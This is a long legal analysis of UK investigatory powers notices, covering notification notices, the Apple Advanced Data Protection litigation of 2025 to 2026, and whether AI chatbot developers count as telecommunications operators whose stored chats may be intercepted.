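The minister can give a notification notice only to an operator, or a person proposing to become one, that "provides (or has provided) assistance" with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. Under this wording, having assisted once is enough, however long ago. The code describes the likely recipients more narrowly, as operators that disclose, or may be expected to disclose, data of significant operational value. It adds that a company already reporting changes under a technical capability notice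 is unlikely to need a notification notice as well.

The changes that a company may have to report are in the *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*, which took effect on 6 June 2025, two weeks before section 258A itself. A change counts if it would have a "material effect" on the company's ability to assist. The Regulations give four examples:

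- changing how long the company keeps data
- changing its ability to provide communications data lawfully
- changing its ability to provide the content of communications lawfully
- closing down a service or system

Whether the effect is material depends on factors such as how many warrants and requests the company receives or can expect, how important the data is, and the company's customer base and market share. The code gives quite broad examples, including moving parts of a network abroad, selling the company, and cutting a retention period from six months to five. In practice, a confidential annex to each notice specifies which of the company's services and systems the notice covers.

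The Regulations exempt operators that serve 10,000 people or fewer and do not intend to serve more. They also exempt a change that fixes a defect in installed software without altering its intended functions. According to the code, a decision to add encryption falls outside this second exemption and "might constitute a relevant change".

A notification notice has far fewer safeguards than a technical capability notice. Section 258A requires the minister to consult the company, to weigh the likely benefits, users, costs and other effects, and to consider the notice necessary and proportionate. But no Judicial Commissioner has to approve it, and the company cannot refer it back for review. It also has no expiry date, because the two-year limit in section 255(5A) covers only technical capability notices and national security notices. The company must keep the notice secret. The main outside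 check is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whose jurisdiction Parliament extended to cover the new notices.

One argument for the lighter procedure is that a notification notice only requires a company to give information about its plans. But that information may be very sensitive, and the government can use it to prepare a more demanding order.

### An AI company that wants to encrypt its chats

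Suppose an AI company has several million British users and is a telecommunications operator, which is not certain for a chatbot provider. Last year, the police obtained an authorisation under Part 3 of the Act and asked the company who had registered a particular account. The company answered and has had no British requests since. It now plans to encrypt users' stored chats with keys that only the users hold, so that it can no longer read them.

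The company's answer to one police request makes it eligible for a notification notice. The condition in section 258A applies to the company rather than to a particular service, so it is met even though the police asked about an account and the new plan concerns the content of chats. The answer would not count if the police had used a court order under another law, because the assistance has to relate to a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Investigatory Powers Act.

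Being eligible does not create any duty, so the company can launch the encryption without telling anyone in government if the minister has never given it a notice.

If the company has a notification notice covering stored chats, it probably has to report the plan, because the encryption would end its ability to hand over the content of old chats, a change listed in the Regulations. The company could argue that the effect is not material because it has only ever received one request, which was not for content. It could add that its servers must still read each new message to answer it, so a warrant could still capture future conversations. The Home Office would reply that expected requests, customer base and market share also count under the Regulations. With millions of users, the company would probably lose this argument, and it would do better to settle the point while the minister is consulting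 it about the notice.

It is uncertain how long the company must then wait, because neither section 258A nor the Regulations set a number of days. Under the code, the company and the minister can use the consultation to agree on a reasonable time, and the company should give earlier warning of bigger changes. The minister will also contact the company within 10 working days if more information is necessary. Once a reasonable time has passed, the company can launch without permission, even if the government has not finished assessing the plan.

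To stop the launch, the minister would have to use another power, most obviously a technical capability notice. Such a notice requires a new consultation and a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The Act provides no urgent procedure for it, although the code allows a Commissioner to approve a notice orally. The company could still launch during the consultation, because the freeze in section 257(3A) does not apply then.

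| The company's position | Must it report the plan? | Must it wait? | Can the minister stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no notice | No | No | Not without giving it a notice first |
| It has a notification notice for stored chats | Probably, a reasonable time before launch | Yes, for that reasonable time | Not under this notice |
| It has referred a technical capability notice for its chat service | Only if a notice requires it | Yes, until the review ends | Yes, for up to 180 days, or longer if the company agrees |
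| The minister has confirmed that notice after review | Only if the notice requires it | Yes, while the notice is in force, if it requires the company to remain able to decrypt chats | Yes, on the same condition |

The outcome could depend on whether a technical capability notice arrives before or after the launch. Before the launch, the company still holds the keys to its users' chats, and a notice could probably require it to keep them, since that is practicable on either reading of "reasonably practicable". After the launch, the minister would need the broad reading, under which a notice can force a company to redesign a service that it cannot read. If the company then referred the notice for review, the freeze would not oblige it to undo the encryption, because it would have lost the ability to read old chats before the notice arrived. Early warning of a launch is therefore valuable to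 the Home Office, even though the warning does not itself stop the launch.

### Whether this is a veto over security updates

Technology companies and their allies argued that the amendments would let the government hold up security improvements. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law described them as sweeping new powers to "delay or block" security changes, and complained that notification notices had no minimum notice period and no clear scope. techUK's *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* presented the British technology industry's view that the changes would hold back technology and worsen conflicts between countries' laws. During the consultation, ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, asked the Home Office to limit notification notices to changes with a demonstrable and significant effect on lawful access. CCIA (2025), a trade association, wanted a broader exemption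 for minor cases. The final Regulations require only a "material" effect, which is probably a lower bar than ITIF wanted.

The Home Office answered that a notification notice gives the minister no power to intervene in a launch or veto it, and that security patches are outside its scope. It also argued that a notification notice does not speed up a technical capability notice or automatically lead to one. It added that the change was not novel, because the notices system had operated for decades without any demonstrable impact on innovation. Outsiders can hardly test the claim about innovation, since companies may not disclose their notices without permission. Section 258A did add something new, because it extended the reporting duty to companies that have no other notice.

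Section 258A supports the Home Office's position on notification notices. It requires a company to report a change in reasonable time, but does not let the minister forbid the change. The critics have a stronger case against the freeze, which blocks changes, sometimes for six months, before anyone has decided whether the notice should stand. A Judicial Commissioner will have approved the notice by then, but without hearing from the company. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* is closer to the text of the law than the claim of a general veto, because it argues that the government could use technical capability notices and national security notices to prevent security updates.

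A security update that fixes a bug is exempt from notification and would rarely fall within the freeze, but one that adds new encryption is not exempt, and this is the kind of change the government most wants to hear about. Hansard's 2025 record, *Draft Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations*, shows that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, argued in a Commons committee debate that June that private companies should not be able to remove investigators' powers unilaterally by changing their technology. Members approved the Regulations without a vote. A notification notice cannot by itself prevent such changes, but it gives the minister time to prepare a technical capability notice, which might prevent them.

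## The notices to Apple, 2025 to 2026

Apple is the only company whose technical capability notice a court has publicly confirmed. The dispute concerns one optional feature of its cloud storage, and no judge has yet decided whether the government acted lawfully.

### Advanced Data Protection

iCloud is Apple's online storage service. It holds copies of customers' photos, files, notes and device backups, and Apple offers two ways of protecting them. Under the default setting, called standard data protection, iCloud encrypts the data and Apple keeps the keys in its own data centres. Apple can therefore help a customer who has forgotten a password, and it can also decrypt the account when it receives a warrant.

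Advanced Data Protection is optional. When a customer turns it on, the keys for most of the data stay only on that customer's devices, and Apple's servers no longer have copies. The phone encrypts a photo before uploading it, so Apple stores a file that it can't open, even when the police serve a warrant. The customer takes on some risk, because Apple can't restore the data if they get locked out. They have to rely on a device passcode, a recovery key or a friend they have chosen as a recovery contact.

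Advanced Data Protection adds end-to-end encryption to ten categories of data, including backups, photos and notes, while another 15 categories have it by default, according to KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026). *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that Apple keeps the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars whether or not the setting is on. Apple also has ordinary account records, such as who registered an account. Detectives investigating someone who uses Advanced Data Protection could therefore get that person's iCloud emails from Apple, but not their phone backup.

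### The worldwide notice

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice in January. According to the summary in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the newspaper described a "blanket capability" to view fully encrypted material and said it had no known precedent in a major democracy. The notice reportedly covered Apple's customers worldwide, including in the United States. The Post's sources included a former White House security adviser. The Times then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story.

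British officials would still have needed a warrant to obtain any data. But Apple would have had to be able to decrypt any customer's data in case a warrant arrived, and it could not do that while only customers held the keys.

Court documents later described the notice as covering the interception of communications and several categories of data in iCloud backups, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. It required Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable". That phrase comes from the 2018 Regulations, so the Home Office seems to have applied a standard obligation to an unusual service. However, the parties were by then preparing to argue the case on assumed facts, and the description in the court documents was not necessarily an official admission of what the notice required.

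Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK. It said that existing users would have to turn the setting off themselves and would get time to do so. Apple can't do this for them, because it needs their devices to send the keys back. In November 2026 Apple had still not set a deadline, so it presumably still can't read the data of British customers who turned the setting on in time and have left it on.

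Commentators disagree about whether Apple complied. The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, treated Apple's withdrawal of the feature as a refusal to implement the order (FIPR (2025)). The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concluded that Apple had "effectively complied" by withdrawing it. The answer depends on which customers the notice covered. If it covered customers worldwide, Apple had not complied, because turning the feature off in Britain left foreign users out of reach. If it covered only British customers, the withdrawal gave the Home Office what it wanted for everyone except those already using the feature.

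### The attempt to keep the case secret

Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Secretary asked the judges to keep secret the existence of the case, its subject and the names of both parties. On 5 March 2025 the government also asked the Tribunal not to list the hearing publicly. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused, saying that holding a hearing without the public knowing about it would be "a truly extraordinary step". The Tribunal's website listed a hearing for 14 March with a case number and the judges' names, but did not name the parties.

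The hearing took place in private. The BBC and nine other media organisations, the PA news agency, campaign groups and five members of the US Congress wrote to the Tribunal in favour of openness.

On 7 April the judges rejected the rest of the government's application. They had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed, but they still found that revealing the "bare details of the case" would not damage national security. Their full reasons are in a private judgment. The public learned that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over technical capability notices, but not whether Apple had received one. The judges said their ruling did not indicate whether the press reports were accurate.

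Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals, Ian Hosein and Ben Wizner, had filed their own claim the day before the hearing. They were challenging an order they had not seen and whose existence nobody would admit. In July 2025 the Tribunal directed the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The judges could then rule in public on how the law would apply if those facts were true, without either side confirming them. The Tribunal planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026 and refused WhatsApp's request to take part.

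### American pressure and the UK-only notice

The US government objected to the worldwide notice almost immediately. In February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that she shared their "grave concern" about any country requiring Apple to create a way into Americans' encrypted data. Donald Trump told The Spectator that he had told the British they couldn't do this, and compared the demand to something "that you hear about with China". The Record noted that a demand covering Americans also appeared to contradict a US-UK agreement that bars each country from intentionally targeting the other's citizens when seeking data from companies.

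In July the Financial Times quoted an official in the UK's technology department, who said that the dispute had annoyed the US vice-president, JD Vance, and that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that Britain would no longer require Apple to create a "back door" into Americans' encrypted data. Her post did not mention anyone else's data, so Britain could keep that promise while still demanding access to British accounts.

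On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued Apple a new order in September, this time covering only British users. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that the US administration had stopped pressing the UK to rescind its order. American pressure therefore seems to have protected Apple's customers abroad but not those in Britain.

On 6 October the Tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", in an order agreed between Apple and the Home Office. The campaign groups' case continued, but the Tribunal refused their request to see the terms of any revised notice. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, suggested to Computer Weekly that Apple may have decided it was unlikely to win against an order limited to the UK.

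In July 2026 Apple brought a second claim. It has not explained the nine-month gap. It may have first referred the notice back to the minister under section 257 for a review, which can take 180 days, or longer by agreement, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. The campaign groups' hearing, which the Tribunal had listed for December 2026, then became impractical. The parties now expect a full hearing of both claims in the first half of 2027.

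### Neither confirm nor deny

Before that hearing, the Tribunal had to decide how much of it the public could attend. It has three levels of secrecy: OPEN proceedings, which anyone can follow; PRIVATE sessions, which in this case excluded the campaign groups; and CLOSED sessions, which excluded both the groups and Apple. Jason Beer KC, a barrister appointed to assist the Tribunal, argued on behalf of those excluded. As long as the government would not say whether Apple had a notice, even the most basic facts of the case had to stay out of the OPEN sessions.

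The refusal followed a long-standing policy of neither confirming nor denying secret intelligence activity. The reasoning is that silence protects secrets only if it is consistent. If officials truthfully denied having given notices to nine companies but refused to comment on a tenth, everyone would conclude that the tenth had one, and criminals would know which service to avoid. Keenan and Basri (2026) write in *The Ticker Tape* that British governments have taken this approach to the interception of communications since the nineteenth century, and stress that it is a policy and not a law.

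At the hearing in September 2026, the Home Secretary argued that confirming the notice would damage national security. Her barrister said that abandoning the policy would "provide material assistance to hostile actors", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. In her written evidence, the Home Secretary said the government had kept to the policy throughout. The campaign groups' lawyers called the refusal to confirm the notice "farcical" because so many American politicians and unnamed British officials had already discussed it.

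The government started with a legal advantage because the Tribunal cannot, under its rules, disclose anything that would prejudice national security, however strong the public interest in knowing, and judges normally defer to ministers about what would do so. But in 2025, in a case in which MI5 had given false evidence, the High Court held that this deference depends on judges being able to have confidence in how the government prepared its assessment. It also held that a party relying on this policy must tell the court about any arguable departure from it and whether anyone authorised that departure.

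The Tribunal gave its judgment, [2026] UKIPTrib 9, on 19 November 2026. It ruled that the Home Secretary had not shown that it would damage national security to reveal, "as is the case", that she had given Apple a technical capability notice.

The government had not followed its own policy. The judges inferred that officials had briefed The Times and the Financial Times with authorisation from ministers, senior officials or special advisers, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Home Office said that it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details of the investigation. The government had also allowed Apple to discuss the matter with senior members of the US administration, which the judges considered another clear departure from the policy.

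The judges also found that there was very little left to protect. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about the notice, and that people could find out by asking Google's chatbot. The Home Office replied that strong suspicion is different from official confirmation. The judges thought this was "a distinction without a difference" here, though in many cases the difference is real, because an adversary deciding whether to abandon a service has to weigh the chance that a rumour is wrong.

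Finally, the government did not show that openness does harm. In April 2025, the Tribunal revealed the existence of Apple's first claim against the government's wishes. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), on the Administrative Court Blog, pointed out that seventeen months later the Home Secretary produced no assessment that the disclosure had caused any damage. The judges found that the evidence they heard in closed session did not support her case either.

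Keenan and Basri describe this as the first time that a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a technical capability notice, or any specific surveillance-related order, against the government's wishes. In the cases that followed Edward Snowden's leaks of American and British intelligence files, the Tribunal relied on assumed facts even though newspapers had published extensive details. The judgment is unlikely to make notices public in general, because it depends on authorised briefings, a diplomatic row and nearly two years of press coverage. A company whose notice had never leaked would have none of that evidence to present.

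The ruling also concerned only what the parties can reveal in court. The Home Office could probably still refuse many freedom of information requests about notices, because the exemption that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) upheld in February 2026 does not require the government to prove harm.

The judges agreed that publishing the whole notice and all the evidence would damage national security. After the parties have exchanged their evidence, the judges will decide which details can be published. They delivered a PRIVATE and a CLOSED judgment alongside the public one.

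### Which notice the Tribunal confirmed

The judges confirmed in their public judgment that the Home Secretary "has given Apple a technical capability notice", but did not state its date or scope. The judgment therefore does not show whether this was the worldwide notice, although some of the press reports the judges relied on were about that one.

The ruling more probably concerned the UK-only notice. Apple's challenge to the worldwide notice ended in October 2025, and the judges were dealing with the claim it brought in July 2026. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from 11KBW, whose barristers acted on both sides, states that the judgment confirms that Apple has challenged "this notice". After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that "This Technical Capability Notice simply requires that they maintain the ability"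 to help investigators. The present tense would be an unlikely way to describe an order that the government had dropped a year earlier.

| | Worldwide notice | UK-only notice |
|---|---|---|
| When the Home Office reportedly gave it | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| Whose data it reportedly covered | Apple's customers in every country | British customers |
| Apple's legal challenge | Brought in early 2025, dismissed in October 2025 | Brought in July 2026, still undecided |
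| Official confirmation | None that clearly refers to it | Probably the judgment of November 2026 |

The date of the UK-only notice is less certain than its existence. Reuters reported that Britain issued it "in July", which in context seems to mean July 2026, but the Financial Times had already reported it in October 2025. Reuters may have confused the notice with Apple's new claim, which dates from July. Alternatively, the minister may have confirmed or changed the notice that month after a review, in which case both reports could be right.

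It is also unclear whether there were ever two separate notices. Keenan and Basri think the Home Office either withdrew the original and issued another, or substantially modified it. A new notice would have needed a fresh consultation and a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and one given in September 2025 would last until September 2027. If the minister only narrowed the January 2025 notice, no Commissioner had to approve the change, and the notice would lapse in January 2027, before the trial, unless the minister renewed it.

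### Whether the notice is lawful

Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, four of which are known from reports of the judgment. It argues that the power does not cover interception outside the UK, and that a minister cannot use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. It also argues that the government did not consult it properly, and that the notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Stanciuc, the Tribunal can decide the first two arguments entirely in public.

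The Home Office's best legal argument is that section 253 should be read broadly. The section expressly mentions removing electronic protection, so a company should not be able to escape that duty by designing a product whose keys it does not hold. The government's spokesperson also made a political argument, telling Martin that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". A judge can authorise the police to search a suspect's home, parcel or car, and the Home Office sees no reason to treat online storage differently.

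There is also a practical argument that a notice with a warrant could be less harmful than the alternatives. When Apple holds no keys, it cannot check its servers for images of child abuse, so any checking has to happen on customers' devices. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and dropped it the next year after criticism. The police can instead hack a suspect's phone, but hacking also weakens security. Two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that hacking conflicts with the demand that governments disclose the software flaws they find. A government that relies on hacking has a reason to keep some of those flaws secret, which leaves everybody's phones vulnerable.

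The spokesperson's claim that the notice only preserves an existing ability is weaker, because it is true only of accounts with standard protection, which Apple can already decrypt. Apple never had this ability for accounts with Advanced Data Protection switched on. To gain it, the company has to hold the keys again or stop offering the feature.

Apple's best legal argument is that section 253 exists to make warrants workable, and that deciding how secure a product may be is a separate power. British courts generally expect clear words before they read an Act as allowing serious interference with basic rights. The reference to removing electronic protection clearly covers encryption that a company can undo, but it does not expressly let a minister stop a company from selling encryption that it can't undo. If the judges accept Apple's argument, they would adopt the narrow reading of the Regulations,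 and other companies could rely on it too.

The argument about interception outside the UK could matter even for a notice that covers only British customers. If Apple stores or processes their data abroad, the interception might take place in another country. The Home Office can answer that section 253 allows a notice to require action outside the UK. Apple would then have to show that this power does not extend to the kind of interception the Home Office wants.

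On human rights, Apple can argue that the notice is disproportionate because it affects so many people whom the police don't suspect of anything. Liberty cites an estimate that about 40 million people in the UK use iCloud. That figure overstates the effect somewhat, since the feature was optional and many of them would never have turned it on. But everyone who hadn't already turned it on has lost the option, and few of them will ever be the subject of a warrant. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar argument in *Podchasov v Russia* in 2024. It held that a Russian law requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages was disproportionate, because it risked weakening encryption for every user. British courts must take the European Court's rulings into account but do not have to follow them, and the Home Office would presumably argue that British warrants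 have much better safeguards than Russian ones.

The campaign groups go further than Apple by challenging the whole system of notices as well as the decision about Apple (Leigh Day's *Liberty and Privacy International complaint against Government’s ‘backdoor’ access to Apple data* (2025)). Their most distinctive argument is that people whose data becomes less secure because of a notice will normally never learn of the notice, so they can't complain or move to another service. In this case they found out only because someone told a newspaper. The Home Office can reply that a Judicial Commissioner approves each notice and that the Tribunal can hear complaints in secret, but neither lets customers object before the notice takes effect.

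The Home Office probably has the stronger argument on the wording of the Act, but the human rights ground is harder to predict. The outcome there may depend on how many serious investigations Advanced Data Protection has obstructed, and the government may ask to give that evidence in secret. The public could therefore learn what the power allows but not whether its use against Apple was justified.

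### Customers' data and Apple's own property

The Apple case shows that the Home Office will use a technical capability notice against one of the world's largest companies, over a security feature that customers already use. It also narrowed its demand when an important ally objected. An American AI developer could hope for similar support from Washington, though in Apple's case that support seems to have helped mainly customers outside Britain.

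The case is a much poorer guide to demands for a company's own assets. Every reported version of the notice concerned data that customers keep in iCloud. Nobody has reported that the Home Office asked for Apple's own secrets, such as unreleased source code or chip designs. The government has publicly defended the notice as a way to pursue terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals, which is a reason to want a suspect's photos and messages. It would be a strange reason to demand model weights, which are not a suspect's communications.

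A chatbot company's stored conversations are much closer to what was at issue in the Apple notices. If the company can read them, it is in the same position as Apple with an account under standard protection, and encryption would not be in dispute. The government would first have to establish that the company is a telecommunications operator. The 2027 trial may not help answer that question, since Apple does not dispute that it is one in any of its four known grounds.

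## Whether an AI developer is a telecommunications operator

The Home Secretary can give a technical capability notice to an AI developer only if the developer is a telecommunications operator or proposes to become one. A company that runs a public chatbot for British users very probably is one. This is less certain for a company that only does research. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of company.

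### The definition

Section 261(10) of the Act defines a telecommunications operator as anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK or controlled from it. Since 2024, the definition has also covered anyone who controls or provides a system that someone else uses to serve people in the UK.

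A telecommunication system, such as the phone network or the internet, exists "for the purpose of facilitating the transmission of communications" by electrical or electromagnetic means. A telecommunications service gives people access to such a system and the means of using it, even if another company owns the system. Section 261(12) adds any service that includes helping people to create, manage or store communications that may travel over such a system. Webmail providers are operators for this reason, although they own few of the cables that carry their customers' emails.

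An AI developer trying to avoid the definition would rely on the word "purpose" and argue that its computers exist to calculate answers, not to carry messages. The Home Office would rely on section 261(12), because a chatbot drafts emails for people and stores their conversations.

The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* calls the definition "intentionally broad", so that the Act remains relevant to new technologies. The code includes cloud services, but it includes websites and apps "only insofar as they provide a telecommunications service". An online marketplace, for example, may be an operator both because it connects people to its site and because it lets buyers message sellers.

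The Home Office goes further in its *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025), which it updated on the day it published the notices code. The communications data code says "any website owner" is an operator, whether or not the site has a chat function. Its examples include streaming platforms, food delivery services and the provider of any app that connects to the internet. On that reading, every provider of an online chatbot is an operator. The law firm Bird & Bird has pointed out that the guidance used to be narrower. The *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2018) said only that many businesses would be operators "in respect of some of their operations".

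The two current codes may differ because they serve different purposes. The communications data code helps the police work out when they need an authorisation to ask a company for records. An official who knowingly or recklessly obtains communications data from an operator without lawful authority commits an offence, so a wide definition of "operator" protects the customers of a food delivery service. For notices, the same wide definition lets the government impose duties on more companies. A developer could ask a court to read the definition more narrowly for notices, and neither code would bind the court, but section 261 provides a single definition for the whole Act.

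Some respondents to the government's consultation thought the definition too broad, and others too narrow. The Home Office said in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Response to consultation* (2025) that it would rather give advice case by case than revise the code.

Parliament drew the line differently in the Online Safety Act. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes the view that this Act covers a chatbot only if it works as a user-to-user service or a search service, or publishes pornographic content. Many standalone chatbots therefore fall outside it. The Investigatory Powers Act has no such condition, but its drafters were not thinking about chatbots. David Anderson, whose earlier reviews helped shape that Act, concluded in the *Independent Review the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*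 (2023) that changes in threats and technology, including AI, would probably require replacing it entirely for the 2030s.

### Five kinds of AI business

The table applies the definition to five kinds of business. It also applies the exemption from the interception and equipment interference obligations for operators that serve 10,000 people or fewer.

| Business | Is it an operator? | Is it exempt under the 10,000-person rule? |
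|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Very probably | Not if it has, or plans to have, more than 10,000 users |
| Programming interface sold to businesses | Probably | Perhaps, if it has few direct customers and no other large service |
| Cloud company hosting another firm's model | Yes | Not if it is one of the large cloud companies |
| Research office with only an internal network | Yes on a literal reading, but doubtful | Usually |
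| Small laboratory with no public product | Only through its website or its plans | Usually, unless it plans a large public service |

Suppose a million people in Britain use a company's chatbot through a website and an app. The company would probably count as a telecommunications operator, because its service helps people to create, manage or store communications. It stores conversations so that users can return to them on another device, much as a webmail provider stores emails. It also drafts emails and lets users share links to their chats. The company could argue that webmail carries messages between people, while a chatbot receives the messages and answers them, like a pharmacist who gives advice by phone. In that case the phone company provides the telecommunications service, not the pharmacist. This argument is reasonable for answering questions, but it works less well for the stored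 conversations, shared links and drafted emails.

A programming interface lets another company's software send text to a model and receive the answer. A British travel agent might use one to answer its customers' questions. The law counts companies as persons, so the developer is offering a service to a "person" in the UK. If the customer is a Canadian travel agent with British users, the 2024 addition to the definition may apply. The developer could argue that it only supplies a component, like a company that makes chips for phones, but unlike the chip maker, it still handles messages after the sale, because it receives every prompt.

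Users are harder to count when a developer provides a programming interface. Suppose the developer has 6,000 business customers, and five million people use those customers' products. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* base the exemption on the number of people to whom the operator provides a telecommunications service. This fits the 6,000 better than the five million, since the business customers are the ones serving the five million. The developer would then be exempt, but only if it sold nothing else. The exemption applies to the operator as a whole, so a developer with a large public chatbot cannot claim it for a small business product.

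The cloud company is the clearest case of an operator, because both codes name cloud services. Its best argument against a notice is that it may have no way to read data its customer has encrypted, and a notice cannot require it to remove encryption that the customer applied. Whether the firm that owns the model is also an operator depends on its arrangement with the cloud company. If the firm runs its own chatbot on rented computers, it is in the same position as any other chatbot company. If it only licenses the model to the cloud company, which runs it and deals with the users, it may not be providing those users with a service.

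Read literally, the Act's definition of a telecommunications operator includes a company that controls only an internal office network. An AI developer might have a research office in King's Cross with no customers, where nobody outside the company can use the email, messaging system or connection to computers abroad. The company would still fall within the definition, which covers anyone who "controls or provides" a telecommunication system in the UK and does not require the system to serve the public. The Act also clearly treats internal networks as telecommunication systems. Section 261(14) defines a "private telecommunication system" that is attached to a public one, and section 3 makes it an offence to intercept messages on a private system without the authority or consent of whoever controls it.

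This reading would cover almost every business in Britain, and the Home Office does not seem to accept it. Its *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* says that a taxi company with no online presence is not an operator, although such a company presumably has telephones and perhaps a radio link to its drivers. A court might well decide that an operator must make its system available to somebody else. Even on the literal reading, most research offices would be below the 10,000-person threshold, so a notice could cover only communications data, such as records of which researcher emailed whom. An employer with more than 10,000 staff on one network might be above the threshold, if a network for employees counts as a service.

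A laboratory of 20 people with no product could come within the definition because of its website. It could also receive a notice as a person "proposing to become" an operator. That phrase covers a laboratory that has decided to launch a chatbot next spring, but probably not one that might sell something someday. Whether the exemption applies also depends on these plans.

If the laboratory has no such plans, it would still lose the exemption under the "any website owner" reading once more than 10,000 people had read its blog, because it would have provided them with a telecommunications service. Hardly any business with a popular website would be exempt, which is a good reason to doubt that the reading is right for notices. The Home Office would in any case have little reason to give a notice to a laboratory with no users, since it expects to give notices to operators that repeatedly receive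 warrants or data requests.

### Which company in a group is the operator

The definition applies to a "person", and each company in a group is a separate legal person. A company does not become an operator just because its parent or subsidiary is one. But several companies in a group can qualify at once, for example one that contracts with users and another that runs the data centres.

Google LLC, the American company, is the most obvious candidate for the telecommunications operator behind Google's consumer services. In 2020, after Britain left the European Union, Google moved its British users from its Irish company to Google LLC. If Gemini's users are on the same terms, Google LLC provides the service to them. DeepMind Technologies Limited, which sells research to the rest of the group, would have to qualify in some other way, such as by controlling a telecommunication system.

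The words "controlled from the United Kingdom" could matter here, because a system whose computers are all in Iowa still qualifies if someone controls it, even partly, from London. If engineers in King's Cross monitor the system that delivers Gemini's answers and can change its settings, that system is partly controlled from the UK, and the operator is whichever company controls it. Other companies in the Alphabet group employ DeepMind's staff, so the engineers may well be acting for Google LLC. A London office can therefore strengthen the argument that the American parent is an operator without making the London subsidiary one. However, a researcher who helps to develop a model does not thereby control the system that serves it.

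techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* described one aim of the 2024 amendments as covering large companies with complex structures "in their totality". The words "or another relevant operator" do not go that far, because each company still has to meet the definition itself.

If the Home Office chose Google LLC as the company able to carry out a notice, it could deliver the notice to Google LLC's London office, but this would not make a London subsidiary responsible for complying. If it addressed the notice to the subsidiary instead, the subsidiary could not tell its American parent without the minister's permission, because the parent is a separate legal person. The *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* says that a recipient will probably need such permission when it can comply only with another operator's help.

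### Whether one service exposes the rest of the business

Under section 261, operator status applies to the whole company, so a developer with one chatbot is an operator even if most of its staff work on other things. But most of the powers apply only to certain types of data.

Communications data must relate to a telecommunications service or system, or to a communication. The Home Office gives the example of an auction house that also takes bids online. The name and email address a customer gives to register for online bidding are communications data, but payment details for the goods and extra details in the customer's profile are not. By the same reasoning, a chatbot customer's registration details are communications data, but the developer's payroll and research notes are not. Interception is similarly limited to the content of communications travelling through a system or stored in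 it.

The main exception is equipment interference, because Schedule 3 to the Regulations extends to "any other information". For equipment interference, a developer's status as an operator could therefore matter well beyond the service that gave it that status.

### Conversations with a chatbot

The Act's definition of a communication includes speech, images and "data of any description", as well as signals that convey anything "between a person and a thing or between things". A question typed to a chatbot and the chatbot's reply are therefore both communications. So are the messages between two AI agents negotiating a hotel booking, even if no human reads them.

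Under section 4 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, interception means making content available to someone who is neither the sender nor the intended recipient. It isn't obvious who the intended recipient of a prompt is. If it is the AI company, the company does not intercept its users' chats by reading them, just as a shop does not intercept the letters its customers send it. But a police officer is not the intended recipient in any case, so copying a suspect's chats to the police as the suspect typed them would be interception.

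The law is less clear on chats the company has already stored. The company could argue that the prompt has reached its destination, and that the stored copy is a business record like the shop's file of letters. The Home Office would point out that section 4 covers a communication stored "in or by the system" after its transmission. The Home Office probably has the better argument for chats that users can reopen, since these work much like old emails in a webmail account. Its argument is weaker for copies the company has moved elsewhere, such as into a training dataset.

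Even if the police lose this point, they have other lawful ways to get stored messages, such as a court order. Users could even be worse off if the company were the recipient, because section 44 permits interception with one party's consent if the police also have a surveillance authorisation. The company could then consent to the police intercepting users' messages.

The suspect in the kidnapping investigation might have been asking a chatbot about empty warehouses. If the company keeps chats and can read them, an interception warrant can cover both old conversations and new ones. The company's servers decrypt each prompt to answer it, and the Home Office's view is that a company that removes encryption for its own business reasons may have to hand over the readable version under a warrant. This would not require a technical capability notice, although a notice would oblige the company to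 keep its ability to provide readable chats.

The police could not get some chats from the company. It cannot hand over a conversation that it has deleted, and a data retention notice cannot make it keep conversations, because such notices cover only communications data. If the suspect uses a model that runs entirely on a laptop, no message passes through the company's system, and the police would have to seize or hack the laptop.

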